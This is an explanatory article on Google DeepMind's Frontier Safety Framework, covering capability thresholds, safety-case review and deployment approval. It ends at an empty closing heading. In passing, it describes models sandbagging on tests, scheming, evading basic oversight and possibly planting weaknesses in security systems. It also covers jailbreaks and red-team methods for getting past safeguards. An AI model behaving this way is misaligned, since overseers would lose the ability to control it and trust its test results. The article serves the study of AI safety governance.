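# Safety case reviews and deployment approval at Google DeepMind

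## The framework and the origin of the approval procedure

Google may release an AI model that has reached one of the company's thresholds for dangerous capability only after an internal body has accepted a safety case for it. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the severe risks tied to that capability have been reduced to an acceptable level. This rule is part of the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for Google's models. Google DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that develops the Gemini models, first published the framework in May 2024 and has since revised it three times. The first revision, in February 2025, introduced the rule.

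The framework deals with severe harm from the company's most capable ("frontier") models, such as help with a biological weapon or with a cyber attack on critical infrastructure. Google handles other risks under its general AI Principles and wider safety practices. Several AI companies began to publish similar frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind published its first version the week before that summit, as Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the models of the time could not yet pose these risks, and hoped to have the framework fully working by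 early 2025.

### Capability thresholds and the tests for them

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), the current edition, defines its central term, the critical capability level (CCL), as a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. To set a CCL, Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then determine the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A CCL therefore describes a model's abilities without safeguards and does not establish whether they would lead to actual harm. Version 2.0 (2025) explained that the company had chosen the levels conservatively and that their connection to real-world harm was unclear.

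For example, a model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1", the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, when it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help, and a footnote defines the additional harm as harm beyond what one would expect in a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach the level even if rival models already offer the same help. Google considers what rivals offer later, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

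The reference scenarios are routes to an attack that Google's analysts consider plausible. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew them from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and called its estimates of the harm highly uncertain. The definition contains no test score, and deciding whether a model has reached the level requires judgement about attackers and scenarios as well as the model.

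Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five CCLs in version 3.1. They are the CBRN level, one for cyber attacks, an exploratory one for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and two for machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the use of AI to build better AI. The lower ML R&D level is unusual because a model reaches it only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Part of the evidence for that has to come from Google's own research record, which Google DeepMind's assessment rules allow.

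Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are set below the CCLs. At a TCL, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google updated when version 3.1 came out, that TCLs are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. There are two so far. The CBRN TCL covers the same kind of attacker as the CBRN CCL, but attacks on a smaller scale. A model reaches the other, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", when it is so good at discovering details of its own deployment and getting around basic oversight that Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. A model at a TCL does not need a safety case, but it does need a residual risk assessment, which looks at the risk left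 once mitigations are in place.

Google mainly uses early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to either kind of threshold. Google's staff build these tests of dangerous capabilities around the threat scenarios described above. The testers give the model scaffolding (surrounding software and tools) and extra computing power, because people will build systems on top of the model that can do more than the model alone.

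Models can also gain ability between rounds of tests, so each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly before it. The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave figures for this margin. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests so that a model would pass them before it came within one testing interval of the CCL. Passing was therefore a warning, while a model that failed would still be more than one interval away, and the next round would take place before it reached the CCL.

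Later versions of the framework dropped the fixed intervals. Under version 3.1, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and assesses later versions of the model if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The alert threshold may now rest on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. When a model crosses it, Google must work out how near the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, but crossing the threshold does not by itself require a safety case. In most cases the plan means applying mitigations. If Google DeepMind finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL, the plan may include a new alert threshold, so the threshold's value as a warning depends on how well the staff justify changing it.

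### Two kinds of mitigation

Security mitigations, such as strict control over which employees can access a model's weights, protect the weights against theft and unauthorized modification. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model can do. Anyone who obtains them can remove the safeguards and use the dangerous capability freely.

Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use. Google can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, act against accounts, verify users, and find and patch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. These measures are mainly meant to prevent misuse, but since version 3.0 of the framework they also have to address harmful behaviour that originates in the model itself.

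Google handles security and deployment mitigations differently. For security, it recommends a level for each CCL, using a scale from the research organization RAND. In version 3.1 it recommends "Security Level 2+" for the three misuse CCLs and Levels 3 and 4 for the two ML R&D CCLs. Level 2+ is RAND's second level with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For deployment, Google uses a procedure instead of a scale, which is to build safeguards, argue that they are good enough, and submit the argument for approval. Google DeepMind explained in 2025 that deployment mitigations need more repeated adjustment and depend more on the specific CCL. The safety case is part of the deployment procedure, so its approval does not settle whether the model weights are secure enough, which is a separate condition.

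### The deployment levels of 2024

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind initially set out four levels of deployment mitigation, alongside five levels of security mitigation numbered 0 to 4.

| Level | Title in version 1.0 | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | Safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse |
| 1 | Mitigations targeting the critical capability | The industry's usual safeguards, aimed at the specific capability, with periodic red-teaming |
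| 2 | Safety case with red team validation | A robustness target based on a safety case, and no release until the safeguards demonstrably meet it |
| 3 | Prevention of access | High confidence that nobody can access the capability at all; the technical means were an open research problem |

Level 2 already contains much of the later procedure. It includes the safety case, a red team (people who attack the safeguards on purpose to find weaknesses) and a bar on release until the safeguards have been shown to work. The safety case was narrower, however. It set a target for keeping the number of incidents below an amount fixed in advance, taking into account the capability and the setting in which people would use the model. Showing that the safeguards met the target was a separate task. In 2025 the safety case became the assessment of the safeguards itself, and the number fixed in advance was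 removed from the text.

Version 1.0, from May 2024, lacked some of the present procedure. In it, Google DeepMind did not define "safety case", name anyone who would approve one, or ask for the case to be reopened after release. The largest gap was that the company had not yet decided which CCL called for which level. It promised, as future work, plans that would "map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels described", and it called the mitigations in the deployment table illustrative. One of the original CCLs concerned models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, but the document did not specify whether such a model would need a safety case or only the ordinary safeguards of Level 1.

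Google made a general promise to pause deployment or development, or add other protocols, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right mitigations were ready. This was meant to ensure that no model with a CCL was released without "appropriate deployment mitigations". But without a mapping from CCLs to the levels, "appropriate" had no fixed meaning.

### One process for every misuse threshold

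In Version 2.0, released on 4 February 2025, Google closed the gap differently for security and deployment. For security, it mapped each CCL to a recommended level. For deployment, it replaced the levels with a single process for all misuse CCLs, which at the time covered CBRN, cyber attacks and ML R&D.

Google DeepMind explained the change in a footnote, writing that it had derived the process from the old Deployment Level 2 because that process "extends naturally" to risks that would have required Level 3 and "is worth applying to all CCLs". Its announcement of the same day, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), gives only the second reason, stating that the company believes all critical capabilities warrant such a thorough process.

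The first half makes sense because Level 3 required a result that nobody knew how to achieve. A safety case can require very strong protection where the risk is very high without anyone having to specify the technique in advance. As for the second half, the single process meant that Google could no longer assign a CCL to Level 1, which allowed release without first showing that the safeguards worked. But the change also removed Level 3's definite standard, high confidence that the capability is out of reach. Under the single process, the required strength of the safeguards depends on what the reviewers consider adequate. It is impossible to say whether the change made the rules stricter or looser for a particular CCL, since Google had never assigned the CCLs to levels.

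Google's executives also had broader reasons for revising the framework. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, said that evaluations and mitigations had to evolve with AI agents and with models that become more capable by computing for longer while in use. The article appeared a week before an international AI summit in Paris. Lue's comments explain why a revision was due, but they do little to explain the choice of a safety case for every CCL, for which the footnote is the better source.

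The process in version 2.0 has three steps:

1. Google develops the safeguards and the safety case together. Staff build a set of safeguards against the capability, assess how robust they are through testing and research on threats, and go back to improve them. The assessment takes the form of a safety case, which weighs factors such as how likely misuse is and what its consequences would be.
2. Before release, a corporate governance body reviews the safety case. Google makes the model generally available only if that body finds the case adequate for each CCL the model has reached.
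3. After release, Google updates the safety case in the light of further red-teaming and changes to its threat models, and it may update the safeguards as well.

The process did not yet cover deceptive alignment, Google DeepMind's term at the time for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. Google DeepMind expected to adopt a similar process for that risk later. It also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations in the field adopted similar ones. Google removed that condition in version 3.0, but it still maintains that the mitigations will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

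Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) extended the review from general availability to external deployments and, for models at an ML R&D level, to large-scale use inside Google. Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) made the safety case a supplement to the residual risk assessment, which Google now also carries out for models at a TCL. According to Rijo, version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026. Google DeepMind organized its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) around the same CCL and TCL assessments.

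## When a safety case is required

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google needs a safety case when it has concluded that a model has reached a CCL and it plans a type of deployment that the CCL covers. The three misuse CCLs cover releases to anyone outside the company, and the two ML R&D CCLs also cover "high-risk" use by Google's own staff. If either condition is not met, Google can proceed without a safety case, though it may still have to assess the residual risk or secure the model's weights to a certain level.

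### How Google assesses a model

Google first has to determine whether a model is new or a version of an existing one. Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, the large initial run from which developers make many variants. A new frontier model is one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. It needs a critical capability assessment before its first external deployment, though some small private releases are exempt. For this assessment, staff use early warning evaluations and other evidence, such as expert opinion, to judge how close the model is to each CCL and TCL.

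For a later version, staff begin with a less extensive check, the material capability change assessment, usually at the end of a round of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. They look at the version's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter forms of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the version is still below the thresholds. A full assessment follows only if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The glossary gives the example of a version that reaches a CCL its predecessor had not reached. Google may also use this check to decide whether models behind its frontier need a full assessment.

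Google DeepMind added the requirement that the gain could undermine the earlier reasoning in version 3.1 of the framework. In version 3.0, it promised a further assessment after any meaningful new capability or material increase in performance, and mentioned possible damage to the earlier reasoning only to explain the rule. It can now skip the full assessment of a materially better model if it judges that the improvement (in translation, say) has no bearing on severe risks. This avoids pointless work, but it also means that Google DeepMind judges the risk before running the full tests that would inform that judgement. Lighter tests could inform it instead, but they are optional.

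A full assessment has four possible results in each area of risk:

| Result | What Google has to do | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below every threshold | Nothing further under the framework | No |
| The model has crossed an alert threshold for a CCL | Work out how near the CCL is, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan | No |
| The model has reached a TCL | Assess the residual risk and have the governance function accept it before a covered deployment | No |
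| The model has reached a CCL | The same, with a safety case in addition | Yes |

A model below every threshold counts as acceptable because it should be unable to contribute substantially to a severe attack or accident. Google still applies its ordinary safeguards to it.

The same rule applies to a model that has crossed an alert threshold but reached neither a CCL nor a TCL, so Google can release it while the response plan is under way. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the response plan could put deployment or further development on hold if the available mitigations might not be sufficient. Google dropped that sentence from version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1, but neither version prevents it from pausing.

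Alert thresholds and TCLs both come before a CCL, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, distinguishes between them. An alert threshold serves only as a warning of a CCL, while a TCL is a capability threshold in its own right, so Google needs internal approval to release a model at a TCL. For the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, Google can also accept the risk if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that would make it dangerous. That conclusion would not be enough by itself at a CCL.

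### What counts as deployment

Google has changed the second half of the trigger in every edition since it introduced the review.

| Version | Releases outside Google that need a safety case at a CCL | Uses inside Google that need one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | General availability only | None |
| 3.0 | All external deployments | Large-scale deployments of models at an ML R&D CCL |
| 3.1 | All external deployments | High-risk deployments of models at an ML R&D CCL |

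In a footnote to version 2.0, Google DeepMind defined general availability as public deployment "intended for production use and without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". This definition excluded releases to selected customers, as well as experimental versions and previews, even those anyone could use. AI companies often release models in such stages. Fortune reported that Google, after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, promised a more detailed technical report once a final version was fully available to the public. If a model released this way had reached a CCL, Google could have complied with the wording of version 2.0 and still postponed the review until after outsiders had started using the model.

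Version 3.0 closed this gap by covering every external deployment. It also covered some internal use because, as Flynn and colleagues explained when they announced it, a model that is very good at AI research might take harmful actions that nobody directed, and its developer is likely to build it into the process of making and running other AI systems. Such a model could cause harm even if it is never released externally. But version 3.0 had no glossary, and Google did not define how large a "large scale" internal deployment had to be.

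In version 3.1, Google DeepMind changed the criterion for a high-risk internal deployment from scale to purpose. The term now covers uses that could enable severe threat scenarios, and the two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D. A small team that gives a model control over training experiments could now come under the rule, while thousands of employees who use the same model to summarize meetings probably would not. Purpose seems a better measure of danger than the number of users, but someone at Google has to classify each use, and the definition gives little guidance beyond the examples.

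Google DeepMind never requires a safety case for internal use under the misuse CCLs. It says they differ from the ML R&D CCLs in which kinds of deployment could lead to severe harm. A terrorist or criminal would normally need access from outside the company, and Google DeepMind considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effective against misuse by employees. It presents no evidence for this and limits the judgement to the present stage. In the same edition, it raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs partly because insiders might steal a model's weights. An employee who could query the model at work would not need to steal the weights to get help with an attack. Some of the possible new security measures, such as dedicated insider risk teams, would help against both theft and misuse by insiders.

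No CCL requires a safety case for further development. Google DeepMind does not say why, but judging by the procedure, the reason may be that staff are still building and improving the safeguards during development, partly by training the model further, so they cannot yet present a safety case for the finished safeguards. The security condition does apply during development, so Google must adequately protect the weights of a model at a CCL even if it never releases the model. The glossary describes internal deployments as releases to Google employees for internal use, but it does not specify when an unfinished model that researchers try out on real work counts as internally deployed.

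### Limited, updated and open releases

Version 3.1 has a separate rule for "low-risk external deployments", its glossary's term for small, private releases to particular outside groups, such as trusted testers. In a footnote, Google DeepMind writes that a critical capability assessment might not take place before such a release if the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL", its abbreviation for either kind of threshold. It adds in parentheses, "including with a safety case where a CCL has been reached".

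Without the assessment, Google may not know whether the model has reached a CCL. On a strict reading, the reviewers must assume that it has. Staff would then write a safety case for the worst case, arguing that a handful of known testers could do little harm even with a very dangerous model. On a looser reading, the parenthesis applies only if Google already knows that the model is at a CCL, perhaps from earlier tests, and an untested model can go to the testers based on a residual risk determination alone. "Even if" fits the strict reading better, because the conclusion would have to hold whatever the tests would have found. "Where a CCL has been reached" sounds more like a known fact, which favours the looser reading. Both readings require a safety case for a model that Google knows to be at a CCL, no matter how few testers there are.

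Gemini 4 Argon went first to a limited group of this general kind, trusted cyber defenders selected for Google's Fairwind Program. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The headline of Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) describes the defenders' access as free of guardrails. Under version 2.0, such a restricted release would not have needed a safety case, regardless of the model's capabilities. Under version 3.1 it is an external deployment, and possibly a low-risk one, since the glossary's definition depends on the size and privacy of the release and does not mention whether the safeguards are on. A small release is not always safe, because vetted users without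 guardrails can get more dangerous help from a model than the public can. There is no sign that Google relied on the exemption here, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains CCL assessments for all the areas of risk.

If Google uses the exemption, it presumably has to carry out the postponed assessment before the first release that is not low-risk. The footnote does not state this, and the general rule refers only to the "first external deployment", which would already have happened. But the reviewers must consider how much each proposed deployment would increase the likely harm, and a finding about a release to ten testers would be a poor basis for approving a public launch.

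An approved model's existing safety case also covers a new version if the change assessment finds no meaningful gain in capability. If the assessment does find one, Google does a full assessment and needs a safety case for any CCL that the new version is the first to reach. A model's name doesn't reliably show which rule applies. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next Gemini 4 model on 28 October, four weeks after Argon's first release, and called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Carbon became widely available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It counts as a version of Argon and starts with the change assessment if it grew out of Argon's foundational training run, but needs the full assessment from the start if it came from a new run. The difference may matter little here, because a marked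 gain in cyber ability should lead to a full assessment anyway.

Open-weight releases, in which a developer lets anyone download the model, are external deployments too. A model at a CCL would therefore need a safety case before Google published its weights. Google DeepMind allows an exception to the security condition if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks, but this exception does not cover the deployment condition. Google would still have to show that the increase in likely harm was acceptable, even though it cannot monitor conversations, close accounts or patch jailbreaks on other people's computers. The safety case would have to rest mostly on other considerations, such as what comparable models already offer.

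### AI research inside Google

Automating AI research is a high-risk internal deployment, but it requires a safety case only if the model has also reached an ML R&D CCL. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower of these CCLs if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. Since version 3.0, the definition has included only "has been used". Under a literal reading, Google finds out that a model has reached this level by using it for research and seeing progress speed up, but the review should come before that use. The first model to produce such an acceleration could therefore do so without a safety case.

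An alert threshold could give earlier notice, since Google may base it on signs of acceleration in its own research. The higher ML R&D level does not have the same defect, because it describes a capability that staff can test for in advance. A model reaches that level if it can replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost.

If a model is below these levels but has reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, Google periodically assesses the risk from misaligned behaviour, including in high-risk internal deployments. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In the Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some components of the work were becoming automated,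 with humans still involved. This partial automation fits the glossary's example of a high-risk use but falls short of the acceleration that the lower CCL requires.

The other example, internal security infrastructure, shows a gap between the two sets of rules. A model at the cyber CCL could help build Google's defences without a safety case as long as it had not reached an ML R&D CCL, because the misuse rule does not cover internal use. The only specific protection against the risk that the model itself might plant a weakness in the system is the residual risk assessment for the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which applies only if the model has reached that level.

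### Uncertain results and Google's own judgement

Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave room for doubt. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind has one rule for a model whose assessment "indicates no T/CCL is reached" and others for a model whose assessment indicates that it has reached one. Neither description fits a model if Google can conclude only that it cannot rule out a CCL. Read literally, version 3.1 requires a safety case only after a positive finding, so this model would not need one. The opposite reading is also arguable, because Google treats a model as acceptable without special mitigations only if the assessment indicates that it is below the thresholds, and an inconclusive assessment does not indicate that.

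The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is met if Google "cannot rule out" the danger. No CCL has a similar clause, although one would have settled whether a model that may have reached a CCL needs a safety case. Such a model will probably have crossed the alert threshold, and the response plan may even include all the safeguards that Google would use at the CCL. But no rule clearly requires Google to write a safety case and submit it for approval.

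Critics can object more generally that Google itself decides whether a safety case is required. Its staff judge whether a new version is materially better and whether an internal use is high-risk, and answering no can spare the company a demanding review and perhaps a delayed launch. The GovAI staff member's analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the TCLs and the clearer account of when Google reassesses a model, but criticizes the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google may consult outside experts "as needed", but does not commit to when it will do so or what information they will receive. The analysis also faults Google for not explaining how significant CBRN harm differs from severe CBRN harm. That difference determines whether a model is at the CBRN TCL or the CBRN CCL, and so whether it needs a safety case.

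Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Its main protection against error is a "safety buffer" between the alert threshold and the CCL. The buffer leaves room for a model's capabilities to grow between assessments and for staff to underestimate them somewhat. Google may also test more often or move the alert threshold when progress is too fast for the buffer to remain adequate.

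This buffer is a reasonable defence against honest mistakes and bad timing. It protects much less against a company that is reluctant to find that a model has reached a CCL, because the same company sets the alert threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and can move it afterwards. The buffer also depends on models showing their full ability in tests. Part of the CBRN assessment in the Argon report addresses the possibility that a model recognizes a test (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperforms. The report also covers independent external testing in each area of misuse. Outside testers make it harder to overlook a dangerous ability, but Google still draws the conclusion under the framework.

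The consequences of a wrong conclusion depend on the risk area. If Google mistakenly places a model just below the CBRN CCL, the model will probably still be at the CBRN TCL, so the governance function will have to accept its residual risk before release, though without a safety case. Google has set no TCL for cyber attacks or harmful manipulation. If it makes the same mistake in either of those areas, and the model has reached no other threshold, version 3.1 does not require the governance function to approve the release.

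## What a safety case is and how its argument is built

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case's argument to be "assessable", which implies that people who did not write it must be able to check it, but prescribes no format, length or notation. The detail on how to write one comes from a small research literature on safety cases for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the framework refers to this literature.

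### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope defines which system the case covers and in what setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The scope also includes the assumptions the case depends on and when it expires. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of better tools and prompting and a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, it has to write a new case.

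The objective of a safety case is its top claim, for example that the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. A developer can also state the claim without numbers, for example that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The arguments break this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical model, a survey of experts or a record of the company's procedures. The developer carries the burden of proof, because reviewers treat the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

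Most of the difficulty in a safety case lies in the steps between claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of step. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts. For example, the developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it poses none in any of several attack scenarios. This works only if the list of scenarios is complete. In a substitution, the developer replaces an untestable claim with a testable one. "The model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" might become "the model failed a set of vulnerability-finding tasks". This works only if the tasks resemble finding vulnerabilities in practice.

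Goemans and colleagues write each such condition into the case as a side-claim that needs its own support. They also list defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it, such as the possibility that the model failed the tasks on purpose. A reviewer can then dispute a particular side-claim or defeater instead of guessing what the developer assumed.

### How it differs from a model card or a risk assessment

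A model card describes a model, typically its training, performance and known limitations. An evaluation report gives test results, and a risk assessment estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. A safety case can contain all of this material, but it also has to explain why the material is enough. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues distinguish it from a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices.

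Suppose a model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. That figure belongs in an evaluation report. To use it in a safety case, the developer would have to argue for three claims that the figure alone does not support: that the requests are the kind an attacker would make, that the attacker could not simply rephrase a refused request until it worked, and that the two answers that got through would not help much with an attack.

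Google DeepMind barely distinguishes a safety case from a risk assessment in its own procedure. It treated the two as the same thing in version 3.0 and separated them in version 3.1, but it lists almost the same considerations for both. The safety case presumably adds an explicit line of reasoning that a reviewer can follow and challenge. Google decides how explicit that reasoning must be, and a few pages of prose might meet the definition as well as a diagram of a hundred linked claims.

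The top claim of Google's safety case is also narrower than the one researchers ultimately want, because it covers only the severe risks of the CCLs that the model has reached. Goemans and colleagues treat a case about cyber risk as one branch of a complete case, in which the developer must also show that risks that are acceptable individually are acceptable in total. Version 3.1 does not explicitly require this for a model that reaches two or three CCLs at once.

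### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

The simplest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for one with the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI. Institute staff observe in a summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that developers implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Google does so each time it concludes that a model is below every threshold.

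The template covers cyber attacks. The developer first lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without technical expertise uses the model to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these will not help with harder ones. It then turns each scenario into proxy tasks, usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Finally, it tests the model on these tasks, alone or with human users, and compares the results with the apprentice's.

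This works for familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a response plan for these. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. The objection is sound, because monitoring can show that the developer would notice and respond to a new attack, but not that the attack won't happen.

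Once a model reaches a CCL, its safety case cannot use an inability argument for that capability, because Google has already concluded that the model, without mitigations, has the abilities needed for severe harm. The argument weakens even before then. The AI Security Institute warns that as scores approach a threshold, it matters more whether the tests capture the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

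The developer then needs a safeguards argument, in which it concedes that the model could help an attacker but claims that its protective measures prevent this. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research paper that the framework refers to for its list of safeguards. The paper contrasts an inability case with a "control" case based on mitigations, and says explicit mitigations become necessary once a model has dangerous capabilities.

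A safeguards argument can still include some inability claims. A developer who relies on filters to stop malicious users still has to show that the model could not cause the harm on its own initiative. Since version 3.0, the framework has also referred to a Google DeepMind paper that makes an inability case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend.

### The safeguards in a misuse case

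*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete safeguards argument for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant would give real help to people planning large-scale harm, roughly like a Google model at a misuse CCL. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

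The developer uses six safeguards, and they correspond closely to the measures that Google DeepMind gives as examples in version 3.1.

| Measure in version 3.1 | Counterpart in the example | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training | Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests | Has to find a jailbreak first |
| Monitoring and analysis | Classifiers that check every request and answer | Has to get past a separate filter, which also logs the attempt |
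| Account moderation | Suspension, then a ban, and a report to the authorities in the worst cases | Loses time and risks prosecution |
| User verification | Identity checks on new accounts | Cannot easily return after a ban |
| Jailbreak detection and patching | An update of the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours | Finds that a working jailbreak soon stops working |
| Bug bounties | Cash for reported jailbreaks, and purchases of jailbreaks on black markets | Competes with others who are paid to expose the same weakness |

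For models at an ML R&D level, where the danger may come from the model itself, Google DeepMind adds other examples of safeguards: limiting what the model can access, auditing, alignment training, and monitoring with escalation to staff.

### From the top claim to the evidence

The developer's top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a certain class of dangers above a fixed limit. Three claims support it:

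1. The assistant can add to this harm only by helping novices along one particular route.
2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own policies, that help will not push the risk above the limit.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

The first claim rests on expert judgement of the capability tests, and the third mainly on the developer's written commitments. Most of the argument supports the second claim, which has three parts: tests of the safeguards give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead, this estimate is below the limit, and the developer can correct a problem within a month of noticing it. If all three hold, the developer always has time to act before the risk passes the limit.

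Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that someone on the dangerous route would need answered. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent. The curve shows how long it takes to get past the safeguards, which is more informative than whether someone broke them, because somebody usually will given enough time.

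Constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers and make the curves erratic, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty to their score. It sets the size of the penalty by having a second red team try to open new accounts despite the identity checks. To keep the estimate cautious, it hires people who are better at this than a typical novice, pays them large sums for success and gives them no shares in the company.

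**From hours to risk.** A delay matters only if it makes attackers give up or fail. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with what they call an uplift model, in which the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* the chance of success after an attacker has invested time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest. Safeguards change *p(t)*. If the red-team curves show that getting a certain number of answers takes 200 days longer with safeguards, an attacker needs 300 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 100. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant, subtracts the risk without the assistant, and compares the difference with the limit.

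As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten attempts a year and half of the attackers persist for 100 days. With the unprotected assistant, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success on reaching day 100 and none before, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 a year. If safeguards delay that 10 per cent chance until day 300 and only one attacker in twenty persists that long, the expected number falls to 0.05. If 0.02 attacks a year would have succeeded without any assistant, the assistant adds 0.03 a year with the safeguards and 0.48 without them.

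**Response times.** Red-team results describe the safeguards at the time of the test. After release, far more people look for weaknesses, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak, a method that works for any question. The developer therefore simulates the worst case, in which every safeguard suddenly stops working. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to rise above the limit because novices still needed a long time to carry out an attack. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. Both periods depend on the example's assumptions, and a month would be far too slow if an attacker needed only a few days.

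Clymer and colleagues use surveys of experts to estimate the number of attempts and how long attackers persist. A company with millions of users could check these estimates against its records of how often people ask for this kind of help, how long they keep trying and how often the classifiers stop them. Google DeepMind allows a misuse case to draw on earlier incidents, and Buhl and colleagues recommend that a developer who has estimated how often a safeguard works should track the actual rate after release. Before launch, a new model has no usage records, so the data have to come from earlier models, which were less capable and may have attracted different users. Logs also omit the attempts that the monitoring missed, and those attempts matter most.

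### Where the example is weakest

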